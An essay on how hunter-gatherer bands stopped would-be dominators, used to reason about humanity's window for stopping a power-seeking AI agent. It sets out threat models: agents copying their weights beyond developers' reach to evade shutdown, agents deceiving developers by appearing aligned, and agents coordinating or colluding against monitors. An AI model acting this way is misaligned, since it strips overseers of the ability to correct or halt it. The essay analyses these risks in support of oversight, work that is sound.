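# The narrowing window for stopping an AI agent before its dominance becomes permanent

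## What leveling means and why timing matters

Leveling is joint action by the members of a group to cut down someone who tries to dominate them. Anthropologists use the word mainly of small hunter-gatherer bands, whose members keep ambitious individuals in check without police or courts. A similar problem has come up in AI safety research, where the individual would be an AI system that seeks power and the group would be humanity. In both settings, the outcome seems to depend a good deal on whether people act before the would-be ruler is too strong to stop.

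The anthropologist Colin Turnbull describes a mild case of leveling among foragers in *The Forest People* (1961). He lived with a group of Mbuti in the central African rainforest who hunted with long nets. The men strung their nets together in a semicircle and the women and children drove the game towards them, so a family could not hunt this way alone, and everybody got some share of the catch. One day an older hunter named Cephu, who had caught nothing, slipped ahead of the line and put up his net in front of the others, where the first fleeing animals ran into it. The other hunters found him there before he could pull back.

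That evening the camp turned on him. Men who normally offered him a seat ignored him, and one told him that animals lie on the ground. Cephu protested that he was an important man and the chief of his own band. A hunter named Manyalibo answered that the Mbuti have no chiefs, so Cephu had better take his band and be a chief somewhere else. The band had four or five families, too few to hunt efficiently. Cephu apologized and gave up the meat, and the others searched his family's huts and emptied even his wife's cooking pot. Later a kinsman quietly took him some food, and before the night was over Cephu was singing with everyone else.

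Anthropologists call a person like Cephu an upstart. In *Hierarchy in the Forest*, Boehm (1999) uses the word for bullies and men who take too much meat, but also for a respected leader who starts giving orders or someone who merely acts superior. The term can be extended to machines, so that an upstart is any individual, human or AI, that tries to gain power over the rest of its group. Boehm calls a band that suppresses its upstarts a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the rank and file jointly dominate anyone who tries to lead by force.

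Some leveling starts before anyone has made a bid for power. In *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari*, Lee (1969) describes how the Ju/'hoansi, whom anthropologists then called the !Kung, spent days insulting an enormous, fat ox he had bought for their Christmas feast. They also insult each other's kills, to check a hunter's pride before it becomes dangerous. A hunter named Tomazo explained that a young man who brings in a lot of meat starts to see other people as his servants, and that "someday his pride will make him kill somebody."

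### From hunters to AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many steps and acts on computers or in the world with little supervision. Its behavior depends on its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts. People store the weights as files, and anyone with the files and enough hardware can run many copies of the model at once. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that human expertise takes years to train and nobody can copy it directly, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. A hunter who wants to rule has to win followers, but an AI upstart might be able to run more copies of itself instead.

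Suppose an agent does make a bid for power. Could people level it, and how long would they have?

Leveling would have to prevent entrenchment, the state in which those a party dominates can no longer remove it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for the permanent disempowerment of people who survive: they have lost meaningful influence over civilization's direction, and they will never again have a realistic means of restoring it. A band with a tyrant meets only the first condition, because the tyrant may still fall. Boehm writes that for tyranny to last among foragers, the tyrant would have to rule until he died, power would have to pass to a successor, and the band's values would have to shift to fit. An AI ruler would not need a successor, because its weights do not age.

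An agent can also become impossible to stop before it has taken anything. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), describes a decisive strategic advantage as, roughly, an AI's ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried. (The phrase goes back to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes.) Because the definition concerns only ability, an agent could hold such an advantage for months and still behave well. During those months, people would depend on its choices because they could no longer stop it.

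How soon any agent could get that far depends partly on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A ten-year takeoff would leave people in a very different position from a ten-week one. It also matters whether people get a warning shot, an AI incident short of catastrophe that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to respond. *Preparing for a warning shot* uses the term more narrowly, for a public display of misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), a useful warning must, among other things, come while an effective preventive response is still possible.

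### The race as an inequality

The window is the time between the first recognizable bid for power and the point after which people could no longer defeat it. The response time is the time people need to detect the bid, agree on what to do and carry it out. People can still win only if

detection time + agreement time + execution time < window

Responding in time does not guarantee success, because the response can still be the wrong one. If people respond too late, they can only hope that the agent makes a mistake or holds back.

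A leaking pipe in an apartment building illustrates all of these parts. Detection is the time between the first damp patch on a ceiling and the moment a tenant notices it and understands what it is. With an AI agent, detection is faster if people record what the agent does and read the records. It is slower if the agent has an innocent explanation ready. Cephu offered one when he said that he had lost touch with the other hunters and put up his net where he happened to be. Unlike a leak, an agent may also hide what it is doing, which slows detection too.

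The tenant can't just close the main valve, because that would cut off everyone's water. First the neighbors have to come to the door, believe the tenant and decide who will pay. The time this takes is called agreement time, and the Mbuti needed only an evening. For an AI agent, it would be short if only a few people had to consent, or if they had settled beforehand what would trigger a shutdown. It would be long if several companies and governments had to act together, disagreed about what had happened, or included some that were making money from the agent.

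Once people decide to stop an agent, someone has to shut it down, and bring in help if the shutdown mechanism no longer works. This would be quickest for an agent that runs in one data center whose staff have practiced shutting it down. Copies spread over many machines in many countries would take longer to find. An agent that hospitals or banks rely on might also take longer to stop, since someone would have to replace its work before people would tolerate switching it off.

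The window is the time left to stop an AI agent before its dominance becomes permanent. Quick copying and rapid AI progress would shorten it, while scarce hardware and good defenses would lengthen it. The window is zero if the agent gives no recognizable sign until it already has a decisive strategic advantage, because even an immediate response would then be too late.

The simple sum leaves out how these quantities affect one another. Slow agreement also slows execution, because an agent with ten copies when someone spots it may have ten thousand by the time everyone agrees. A partial measure, such as cutting off the agent's access to money or new hardware, can lengthen the window while people argue about the rest. People can also do some of the work before any race begins. Tenants who decided last year that anyone may close the valve have an agreement time close to zero. A warning shot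 could give people a similar head start if they used it to decide what they would do next time.

People who act on every early warning sign will sometimes intervene when nothing is wrong. Policymakers face a version of this problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma", because early action can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

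### Acting early, or facing a limited opponent

Cephu put up his net in the last drive of the day, and before dark the Mbuti camp had caught him, argued the matter out and taken the meat. Their speed may not be why the leveling worked. Cephu could not hunt properly without the others, and a month later he still would not have been able to. His strength would have stayed well below the camp's, so the others could probably have put up with him for a whole season and then stopped him just as easily.

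A little arithmetic separates the two explanations. Let the upstart begin with strength S and double it every d weeks, and let C be the strength that the rest of the group can bring against it. The window is the time the upstart needs to grow from S to C:

W = d × log₂(C / S)

Suppose an upstart begins with a thousandth of the group's strength and doubles every week (the figures are only for illustration). The window for stopping it is about ten weeks. Doubling the group's strength adds only one week, while an upstart that doubles every half week cuts the window to five. Extra strength therefore adds little time against steady doubling, and the group should act early. If the upstart's strength can never rise above half of the group's, the window never closes. The group can be slow and quarrelsome and still win, and acting early only makes stopping the upstart easier or less bloody.

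Real strength is not a single number, and C can change. A frightened group musters less strength than a calm one, and a member who joins the upstart weakens the group while strengthening the upstart. Winning over members is one way an upstart with a low ceiling might raise it. *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* (Wrangham, 2021) assumes that subordinates always benefit from killing a selfish dominant male if they can do it with little risk or effort and before he can form his own coalition. That assumption includes both explanations. The killing takes little risk or effort because a few others can surprise one man, and he has no coalition because they acted in time.

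The two explanations have different implications for AI. If foragers succeeded because they acted early, people facing an AI upstart should care most about spotting its bid for dominance and agreeing quickly on a response, and the foragers' success is some reason to think this can work. If foragers succeeded because no single hunter can grow more powerful than a band, their success is much weaker evidence about an opponent that can multiply. People would then have to create a limit that already existed among foragers, perhaps by restricting how much hardware any one agent can reach. Both explanations could be partly true, in which case it matters how much each contributed to the foragers' success.

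### One agent, many agents, or no bid at all

In the simplest case, a single agent makes a bid for dominance, possibly through many copies that follow one plan. People then have one agent to stop and one period in which to stop it. Carlsmith thinks they should try to make sure that no single AI system can ever win alone, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to each system.

A joint bid for power by many agents is harder to guard against, because people may be counting on some of those agents for their defense. Carlsmith gives the example of a superintelligent hacker that people can keep out only with a superintelligent security system. If the security system sides with the hacker, a window that looked long enough may close at once. Agents could also seek power without coordinating, as they do in two of the four kinds of decisive strategic advantage that Carlsmith distinguishes.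 The time between their attempts then matters a great deal. If two agents break loose six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second starts, but if they break loose within a few days of each other, people have to try to stop both at the same time.

Humans could also gradually lose power without any AI trying to seize it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served people fairly well in large part because they needed people's labor and thinking. Firms and governments that replace people with AI may outcompete those that don't, and as more people are replaced, workers and voters lose leverage. A state that relies on taxes from AI profits has little reason to ensure its citizens are represented. Citizens might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but the companies that gain from replacing them would use their growing wealth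 to influence it too.

No agent in this account has to seek power. There is therefore no recognizable first bid from which to measure a window, and no upstart to ridicule or shut down. Yet the loss could be as permanent as after a takeover. Leveling does not fit this problem because people would have to change what companies and governments gain by replacing people. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

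## How forager bands stopped would-be rulers, and when they failed

Cephu's treatment is one case from one camp. To find out how common such treatment is, Christopher Boehm searched the ethnographic literature on about fifty small societies, from nomadic bands to settled villages, for reports of people acting against a leader or another man who tried to control them. He sorted the reports by what the people did, from grumbling to killing, and published the results in a 1993 article. The P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* reprints parts of the article.

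Boehm disagreed with colleagues who explained equality mainly by circumstances. The anthropologist Morton Fried thought that nomads stayed equal because small groups that keep moving cannot accumulate wealth. Others pointed to scattered food, changing band membership, or gambling, which spreads winnings around. Boehm called such mechanisms automatic because they work regardless of what people intend. He doubted that they fully explained equality, since many egalitarian peoples farm or herd. He argued that in all these societies, followers deliberately kept their leaders from dominating them.

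Boehm admits in his 1999 book that the evidence is patchy. Many reports mention a single instance and give almost no detail, and several hundred ethnographies of foragers contain only a few detailed descriptions of a political crisis. Most anthropologists had gone to study something else, their grasp of the language was usually limited, and a visit of a year or two can easily fall between two crises. The survey is therefore good evidence of what bands do to upstarts, but poor evidence of how often they had to do it and even worse evidence of how often they tried and failed.

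### From an insult to an arrow

The insults that greeted Lee's Christmas ox were part of a larger routine. Boehm, drawing on Lee's work, writes that a !Kung hunter who has killed something big sits by his fire and waits until someone asks about it. He then answers that he is no good at hunting and saw nothing, or maybe just a tiny animal, and the other man knows at once that there is a lot of meat to fetch. The owner of the first arrow to hit the animal hands out the meat, and the men trade arrows so often that the owner may not even have been on the hunt. A good hunter therefore gets few chances to put other families in his debt.

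A man who boasts or acts superior can expect ridicule and open criticism, and in a camp of thirty people he has no one else to turn to for respect.

If a would-be ruler starts giving orders, the others can ignore them. The anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with a small band of Utku in the Canadian Arctic in the 1960s, saw this happen to Inuttiaq, the man who had adopted her. He led the band's Christian services and tried to make the congregation stand at certain points. At first people stood, but more and more of them ignored him, and once most did, he gave up. Boehm thinks they hardly cared about standing but worried about where such orders might lead. People also feared Inuttiaq, because he never lost his temper and they said a man like that could kill if he ever did. Individually they were careful not to cross him, but he couldn't frighten the whole congregation at once.

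Ostracism is harsher, and Briggs experienced it herself. The Utku dislike any show of anger, but they put up with hers for more than a year. Then some visiting sportsmen ruined one of the band's two canoes and asked for the other. Briggs angrily told the sportsmen that the Utku depended on it, and after that the band began to avoid her. Nobody was rude, but for three months few people came to her tent, and those who did soon left. When she kept her temper for a while they warmed to her again, and they relaxed fully after a third party explained that she had been angry on their behalf.

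The same ostracism could be much more dangerous for an upstart who lives by hunting, because he may not be able to feed himself if nobody will speak or cooperate with him. But he may regain his partners if he changes his behavior.

Desertion needs even less confrontation. The others pack up and leave the would-be leader with nobody to lead. A mobile band can do this easily because it has no fields or storehouse to abandon. Expelling him takes more unity, and probably some threat of force in case he refuses to go. Bands use these measures on someone who has already ignored mockery and avoidance. Neither measure makes him harmless, because he may follow the camp or behave the same way in another one.

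The last resort was killing, and Boehm's 1993 article lists cases from several continents. In parts of Arnhem Land, Aboriginal Australians killed aggressive men who tried to dominate them. The Iliaura, also in Australia, handed over a quarrelsome man they thought strong in magic to a vengeance party of another people, the Arunta. The Yaruro in South America killed a chief who had made his own deals with outsiders. Boehm left out some killings that look similar. The Gebusi of New Guinea killed people they took for sorcerers. These people tended to be unusually aggressive, but an anthropologist who knew the Gebusi did not believe they were consciously choosing aggressive people.

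The mild sanctions may work only because everyone knows that execution is possible. Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, points out that a strong enough bully can take food from others even if nobody wants him as a partner, as a male lion feeds on kills that females made. In his 2021 paper, Wrangham adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has shown that ostracism can control such a man without the threat of execution. If he is right, the Utku could stay polite partly because execution remained an option.

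### Why planned killing is cheap

In an open fight with the strongest man in a band, whoever attacks first is likely to get hurt. Wrangham thinks people solved this problem through what he calls targeted conspiratorial killing, in which several people agree on a victim, plan the attack, and strike when he cannot fight back.

Among hunter-gatherers, Boehm writes, the band most often chooses one executioner in advance, typically a relative of the man to be killed, who kills him from ambush. Sometimes the group attacks together. In other cases one man kills a disliked person on his own initiative and the others approve. Choosing a relative makes sense given what Boehm says about societies with blood feuds, where killing an aggressive man brings retaliation from his clan unless his own clan does the killing.

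All of this depends on language. While the target is out hunting, people can tell each other that they want him dead, ask whether others feel the same, and arrange to meet somewhere the next day, none of which chimpanzees can do. By the time the target learns of the plan, it is too late for him to gather friends.

Secrecy also makes slow agreement less risky. A band might talk for a month about whether to kill a man, and he could use that time to win allies if he knew about the talks. But Wrangham notes that someone who kills without the community's agreement may be seen as the next danger and killed too. The plotters therefore have to sound out enough people beforehand, and any of those people could warn the target. People planning against an AI agent would find it even harder to keep their plans secret if the agent could read their messages.

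Boehm believed that chimpanzees already single out bullies much as people do. Wrangham reexamined the 13 severe attacks Boehm relied on, in which chimpanzees attacked adult males of their own community. Seven of the victims died at once or within days. The top-ranking male, or alpha, was among the attackers six times and was the victim only three times. Attackers were wounded in three cases. More than half of the gangs had five members or fewer, whereas nine out of ten lethal attacks on males from other communities involved at least six attackers.

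The death of an alpha called Pimu is the best example of the difference. Pimu was grooming a rival, Primus, when he bit him on the hand for no obvious reason. Primus bit him in the face, and the two fought for several minutes until Primus left. Four other males, who seem to have heard the fight and taken their chance, then arrived and attacked the wounded Pimu on and off for more than two hours, while two males made some effort to defend him. Pimu died, and Alofu, who had led the attack, became the new alpha. In each of the attacks Wrangham could assess, the leader of the gang became or remained alpha, whereas nobody takes the place of a bully executed by a forager band.

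Thirteen attacks is a small sample, and observers knew three of them only from the aftermath, but Wrangham says no other data are available. The attacks support his view that they were unplanned reasonably well, because conspirators would normally go to their victim. In four of the five attacks observed from the start, the victim had walked up to the attackers.

### The dispute over weapons

Ryan Earley, reviewing Boehm's book in American Scientist (2000), says Boehm considered weapons, intelligence, language and morality key to the evolution of equality. Wrangham accepts most of this list but doubts that weapons were decisive. The argument for their importance goes back to James Woodburn, who observed that men with hunting weapons can easily kill one another. Herbert Gintis, Carel van Schaik and Boehm later argued that lethal weapons ended the rule of the strongest male among human ancestors,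 because several weaker men could now kill him far more easily.

Wrangham's objection is mostly about dates. He thinks the human lineage began to breed out hot-tempered aggression a little over 300,000 years ago, when skulls with shorter faces, smaller teeth and reduced brow ridges appear. Good spears date back at least 400,000 years and arrows only 60,000 to 70,000, so no known improvement in weapons coincides with the change. Other human species, including Neanderthals, apparently had lethal weapons too but do not show the same changes. Besides, wolves and chimpanzees kill adults of their own species without weapons, at little risk to themselves, when enough of them attack together.

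Wrangham's own explanation has a gap in the same place. It depends on language having become good enough for plotting before the change began, and only in the ancestors of *Homo sapiens*. He concedes that apparently nobody has explained why that happened, and scholars argue fiercely about how well Neanderthals could talk.

This dispute matters less than one might expect for explaining how bands stop upstarts. Wrangham is asking what changed 300,000 years ago, and a weapon that every human species already had cannot explain why one species became different. But it could still be a large part of why no man in a recent band can rule by force. Woodburn found that among the Hadza of Tanzania, a single person can kill a bully by stealth, at little risk and without a coalition. A bully in such a camp has to worry about everyone he has humiliated, including the weakest. Since he has the same weapons,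 they give the greatest advantage to whoever strikes first.

### Did bands win because they acted early?

Much of this leveling happens very early. The !Kung mock a hunter before he has done anything wrong, and the Utku stopped Inuttiaq when all he wanted was for people to stand up. Speed does not seem to be essential, though, since the documented bands that acted late do not appear to have ended up with a tyrant.

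Franz Boas describes a case on Baffin Island in *The Central Eskimo* (1888). A man named Padlu had taken another man's wife. When the husband came to kill him, Padlu shot him first, then killed two more men who came, one after the other, to avenge the death. His neighbors wanted him gone but did not dare attack. A headman from elsewhere came to the settlement and asked every man there whether Padlu should die. They all agreed, so the headman went deer hunting with Padlu and shot him in the back.

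Richard Lee's book *The !Kung San* (1979) contains a bloodier case. A man named /Twi (the slash stands for a click) had killed three people before the community decided to kill him. The first attacker shot him in the hip with a poisoned arrow. Before the poison weakened him, /Twi stabbed a woman in the face and shot her husband. The others then shot arrows at him until, as one of them said, he looked like a porcupine. Men and women speared his body so that they all shared the responsibility.

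Both men had intimidated people for some time and had killed three of them, and both still lost. Boehm's survey describes similar cases in less detail. Eskimo communities killed recidivist murderers, which means they had let these men live after a first murder. The Netsilik, another Arctic people, executed a shaman after he had begun to dominate them. Waiting harmed the victims and the woman with the cut face, but it did not let the upstart escape.

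The limit on one man's strength explains this better than speed does. Padlu was no harder to shoot in the back after his third killing than after his first. A forager has to sleep, and he cannot watch everyone he hunts with. Boehm writes that in bands and tribes without feuds, a whole community can readily kill a man because he has no bodyguards or loyal police. He would have little to reward them with, since meat spoils and custom obliges him to share it. A killer could become twice as feared without doubling the number of people needed to kill him, and his murders may even have reduced his support, because each one gave another family a reason to join the plot.

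Speed still matters, because early leveling may be what limits how much power one person can gain. If the !Kung stopped swapping arrows and insulting meat, good hunters might slowly gain followers who owed them something, and a man with ten such followers would be harder to stop than /Twi. Magic could also make a man harder to stop. Briggs compared Inuttiaq's orders in church to the way traditional shamans worked on people's beliefs to increase their own power, and a reputation for sorcery can frighten a whole camp in a way that physical strength can't. That may be why the Iliaura let outsiders deal with the man who was strong in magic.

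Failures of leveling may also be undercounted. A band whose upstart won might break up, or its descendants might appear in the literature as a people with chiefs, and no anthropologist would list either outcome as a failure. So the late cases show that bands could wait and still win, but not how often they waited and lost.

The limit on how powerful one person could become probably determined whether a band could stop an upstart at all, while how quickly the band acted mostly affected how many people got hurt first. Acting early seems to have mattered more against the small advantages that help someone build a following than against a violent individual. The foragers' record is therefore only limited reassurance about an AI agent that can multiply.

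### How the ceiling rose

Leveling eventually failed in most of the world. Boehm assumes that people were basically egalitarian until about 12,000 years ago. By about 5,000 years ago, more and more of them were living in chiefdoms, where some individuals inherited high rank and the right to lead. The first civilizations grew out of some of these chiefdoms, often under despots.

Settling down was not enough to cause this, since villagers with gardens could evidently go on leveling their leaders for a long time. Boehm's 1993 article says that most egalitarian peoples are neither foragers nor nomads, and in the passage that the P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation* reproduces, he counts even incipient chiefdoms among the societies in which the rank and file dominate. Farming was not necessary either. Foragers on the Pacific Northwest coast of North America caught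 and stored salmon from huge seasonal runs, and *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (2026) cites archaeological signs of inequality there, including slavery.

Stored food removes several of the limits that had held one man back. Fresh meat has to be eaten or given away within days, but a man can guard a store of dried fish or grain and decide who eats from it in a bad winter. He can also use it to feed men who don't hunt and who will fight for him. A family that leaves a bad leader has to abandon its own stored food, and often a house or a cleared field, so leaving is harder than it was for nomads.

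Kin could serve as followers without being paid. In a feuding society, an aggressive man from a large clan has protection that /Twi never had, because his relatives will avenge him whether or not they liked him. His clan can still kill him, but its members would have to agree to it, and they gain the most from his success.

Inheritance then made killing a ruler less effective. A band that shot a bully was rid of the problem because his strength died with him, whereas a chief's storehouse, followers and title passed to an heir who could use them immediately. People still often assassinated chiefs and kings, but another ruler usually took over, as happened after chimpanzees killed Pimu.

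Wrangham writes that the power of leaders in large societies depends on the strength of their coalitions, and hardly at all on whether they could win a fight. The limits of a single body held back would-be rulers in forager bands, but they don't constrain someone who can command many people.

### A model in which nobody seizes power

In *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership and despotism* (2014), Simon Powers and Laurent Lehmann modeled the change. In their model, people may prefer to live with a leader or without one. Leaders help a group coordinate work that produces more food, such as building an irrigation system, and keep a share of the surplus. The size of that share can evolve over generations. While groups are small and people can easily live without a leader or move elsewhere, leadership is voluntary and greedy leaders do badly.

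Powers and Lehmann find that this arrangement turns into despotism under two conditions. The surplus must make the population grow until living there without a leader is no longer viable, and leaving must be hard enough that followers cannot escape a leader who takes too much.

A simplified calculation, which is not Powers and Lehmann's own, makes the logic easier to see. Suppose a follower produces R under a leader, who keeps a fraction z of it. Elsewhere the follower could get A without any leader, but moving there costs c. Staying is worthwhile as long as

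(1 − z) × R ≥ A − c

so the largest share the leader can take without losing the follower is

z = 1 − (A − c) / R

If R is 10, A is 8 and people lose nothing by moving, the leader can take at most 20 percent. If they lose 4 by moving, the limit rises to 60 percent. If crowding then cuts A, the value of life without a leader, from 8 to 5, the limit rises to 90 percent, although the leader has become no stronger, braver or more useful.

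The leader in this story never has to make a recognizable bid for power. Each follower accepts a bargain that is better than the alternative, while the alternative gets worse. Even a band that was very good at spotting bullies might end up with a ruler this way. A model can only show that such a path is possible. Powers and Lehmann think the conditions were probably first met when people intensified food production in the Neolithic, the age of early farming, but real chiefs surely used violence as well.

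The history does not cleanly separate the two explanations. Storage and followers increased the power a would-be ruler could gain, but groups also grew, and a thousand villagers cannot meet around one fire and agree to kill him as thirty foragers can. Slower agreement may have contributed to the rise of chiefs, but it was probably not the main cause, since some bands acted very slowly and still stopped would-be rulers.

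Hierarchy of this sort was not permanent either. Boehm sees the democracies of the past few centuries as a partial return to the foragers' arrangement, with ordinary people again keeping their leaders in check. That partial return took around five thousand years, and he does not think large nations can do entirely without central leadership.

### Doubts about the record

Some anthropologists would say that this account gives too much credit to human intentions. If scattered food and constant moving keep people equal anyway, the insults and plots may make little difference. *Human prestige psychology* gives this view some support: comparisons between societies suggest that unpredictable food favors equality, because groups that share can better survive a run of bad luck. Boehm replies that egalitarian societies exist in many different environments and have little in common except small local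 groups and a strong dislike of being bossed. Foragers also work hard to stay equal, and nobody would need to ambush Padlu if moving camp were enough to keep him from dominating others.

These views are more compatible than the argument suggests. Ecology could have limited how much power anyone gained, by making it hard to hoard food or keep followers, while deliberate leveling restrained individuals who tried to exceed that limit. That would also explain why leveling so often failed once circumstances changed, even though people presumably resented domination as much as ever.

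Wrangham acknowledges that nobody knows how many would-be despots people killed in the Pleistocene, which ended nearly 12,000 years ago. Even for recent foragers the record of executions is thin, because the practice tended to disappear very rapidly, so he relies on indirect evidence. Domestic animals tend to have shorter faces and smaller teeth than their wild relatives, and breeders who selected foxes only for tameness also produced other changes typical of domestication. Human fossils show similar changes, which could mean that people domesticated themselves by killing the most aggressive men. But the changes could also have arisen separately and for other reasons, and even a firm link to tameness would not show that executions caused the tameness. This is a serious weakness in his account of human evolution, but it matters less for the claim that bands can stop upstarts, which rests on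 what anthropologists learned from living people.

Those living people may still be a misleading sample. Recent foragers such as the !Kung and the Hadza are strikingly egalitarian, but some Pleistocene groups may have lived on richer coasts and rivers, more like the salmon fishers of the Northwest. *Human prestige psychology* mentions that certain forms of leadership may have emerged early in human evolution. Boehm would reply that he generalizes only from mobile bands, whose way of life most resembles that of people in the late Pleistocene. If he has overestimated how common such bands were, leveling failed more often, and much earlier, than his account allows. The failures would probably have come in places with plentiful, easily stored food, where it would have been hardest to limit one man's strength.

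## The argument that there may be only one chance

The first man to attack /Twi failed to stop him, but the camp still had plenty of arrows, and others killed /Twi. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that people who failed to stop a powerful enough AI would not get a second try.

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has written about the dangers of AI for about two decades. He set out this argument in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) and defended it in a 2026 essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and ASI is artificial superintelligence, an AI far smarter than people.) Both works concern what AI safety researchers call a critical try, an attempt whose failure prevents any further attempt. Here the attempt includes both alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers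 intended, and whatever people have prepared in case alignment fails, such as monitoring the system or planning how to shut it down.

### From weak systems to the first dangerous one

Yudkowsky grants in the 2022 list that developers can learn a lot from weak AI systems that won't kill anyone if mishandled. But once they run a system that could kill everyone, a bad enough mistake leaves nobody to learn from it. He thinks most of the danger comes from this. He writes that if people could go back four years every time an AI destroyed the world, they would work out within a century which ideas succeed.

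Having only one chance matters mainly because the first dangerous system may behave differently from the last safe one, and Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect that it will. Developers can't train an AI by letting it take lethal actions and penalizing it when the operators die, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behavior carries over to dangerous ones. A more intelligent system also has options that a weaker one lacked, and a problem that an early patch suppressed may come back. Some problems may not appear until very late, because an AI doesn't face the choice of whether to replace its programmers until it has a realistic way to do so.

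A system that becomes able to deceive its developers by looking more aligned than it is could hide other problems from them. If this ability appears about halfway through the sequence of serious problems, roughly half of those problems will first appear in systems that may already be deceiving the people looking for them. Yudkowsky offers the halfway point as a guess made in ignorance, so the fraction is not reliable.

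Yudkowsky does not think alignment is impossible. He writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He draws a comparison with neural networks, which researchers mostly built for decades with a fragile mathematical function called the sigmoid. They eventually found that a much simpler function, which just replaces negative numbers with zero, works far better. Researchers tend to find simple, robust solutions after a long period of trying worse ones. Yudkowsky expects people to meet the first dangerous AI while their alignment methods are still fragile in the way sigmoids were.

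The world also can't just stay with weak systems. Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so too. The big developers could delay this by all holding back together, but they couldn't prevent it unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. So there is a deadline as well as a critical try. A commenter on the 2026 essay explains the difference by imagining an asteroid heading for Earth. People face only a deadline if they have time to launch a mission, watch it fail and launch another, but they face a critical try if their plan is a shield close to Earth that they can't test until the asteroid arrives.

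### What happened to Viking 1

NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade seriously. No technician could reach it, but the engineers had foreseen that something would need fixing and had built the lander to accept new software by radio. On November 11, 1982, they sent an update that would stop each battery discharge at a minimum voltage instead of after a fixed time. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. The engineers tried to work out where the antenna was pointing, but they never regained contact.

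If the update had overwritten the camera software instead, the engineers could have sent another update the next day. This error was final because it cut the radio link they used to fix errors. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky compares that link to the wings of an airplane, which hold it up without making it weightless. Likewise, the link let the engineers correct errors on the lander even though the lander itself was out of reach.

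AI developers can retrain a system, cut off its access or switch it off, much as Viking's engineers could correct the lander by radio. While these methods still work, a misbehaving agent is like a lander with a faulty battery program. An agent that has copied its weights to machines its developers don't control is more like a lander whose antenna points away from Earth. The comparison may understate the danger, because Viking's software had no goal that losing contact would serve, whereas an agent that acts to preserve its present goals has a reason to disable the means of correction first.

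The example is weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen, though. NASA might have caught the mistake by trying the update on a copy of the lander's computer, and AI developers can likewise test a shutdown mechanism before they need it.

Yudkowsky answers this with the example of another lost spacecraft, NASA's $813 million Mars Observer, which went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapors had leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness and then exploded. NASA knew the relevant physics extremely well, had experience from earlier probes and could test parts in a vacuum chamber. The earlier learning helped a great deal, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of weightlessness, and NASA still lost the spacecraft.

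Yudkowsky's third example concerns gradual events. After the First World War, France built the Maginot Line, a chain of border fortresses, and left the forested Ardennes more lightly defended. French commanders thought a German army would need at least three days to get through the forest, and more likely a week, which would give them time to bring up troops. In 1940 the Germans got through fast enough to win. He simplifies the history somewhat, since France partly meant the line to steer a German attack into Belgium, where its best forces would meet it, but his point still holds. Although the Germans arrived one battalion after another and France could learn from the first, it couldn't rebuild its defenses before the rest came.

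### Four ways of being able to win

People face a critical try against AI only if an agent, or a set of agents, becomes able to win. Carlsmith therefore places the first critical try when AI first holds a decisive strategic advantage, though people won't necessarily know when that happens. He distinguishes four kinds of advantage, which differ in how many agents have to act and how closely they have to act together.

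With a unilateral advantage, one agent could take over without the help of any other AI. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to avoid this critical try by keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no single agent gains such an advantage. That becomes harder if an agent can quickly copy or improve itself, or if it starts out far ahead. People have only until an agent gains this advantage to notice and correct the problem. After that, the agent may show no sign of the problem until it acts, when it would be too late to stop it.

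A set of agents has a coordination advantage if they could take over together and are able to coordinate to do it. Carlsmith considers this harder to avoid, because people will probably need some agents to hold others in check, as in his example of the hacker and the security system. To keep the agents from conspiring, people could monitor or block communication between them, or rely more on ordinary software and on AI tools that are not agents. This might work against agents that are only somewhat superhuman, but he doubts that it would work against highly superintelligent ones whose interactions nobody can understand. If development continues unabated, he expects some set of agents to have this advantage eventually. People could correct the problem only until the agents were able to coordinate, and the agents' agreement might leave no visible trace.

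Agents can also act at about the same time without any agreement. Carlsmith says that agents have a short-term correlation advantage if people would lose when enough of them each sought power within a short period. He thinks this is even harder to avoid than a coordination advantage, because cutting off communication between agents does not prevent it. Many agents are very unlikely to choose the same moment by chance, but they might have a common reason to do so. A war or a natural disaster could make a bid for power look more promising to all of them, and one agent's visible bid could prompt others to join in before people tighten their controls. People might have only a few days between attempts.

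The last kind is a long-term correlation advantage, in which uncoordinated attempts spread over a long period would be enough for AI agents to win. This is worse for people than the short-term kind, because even loosely related attempts could add up to a defeat. It is also easier to avoid, because people may have months to deal with one escaped agent before another gets loose.

Something like a coordination advantage already exists among humans. Carlsmith notes that no human today could take over the world without other people's cooperation, but certain groups perhaps could, or could at least take over a country. He thinks it is worth asking how much people's lack of worry about this depends on those groups' motives and how much on other obstacles, since some of those obstacles may not hold back AI agents.

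### Learning nothing and not learning enough

Carlsmith points out that anyone who sips from a bottle of water is making a critical try with respect to whether it contains a deadly poison. People do this without worry because they have good reason to think the water is safe. They also sometimes get difficult things right on the first attempt, as with the moon landing, by practicing in similar situations where less is at stake. So the argument also depends on the claim that safe practice with AI won't resemble the dangerous case closely enough.

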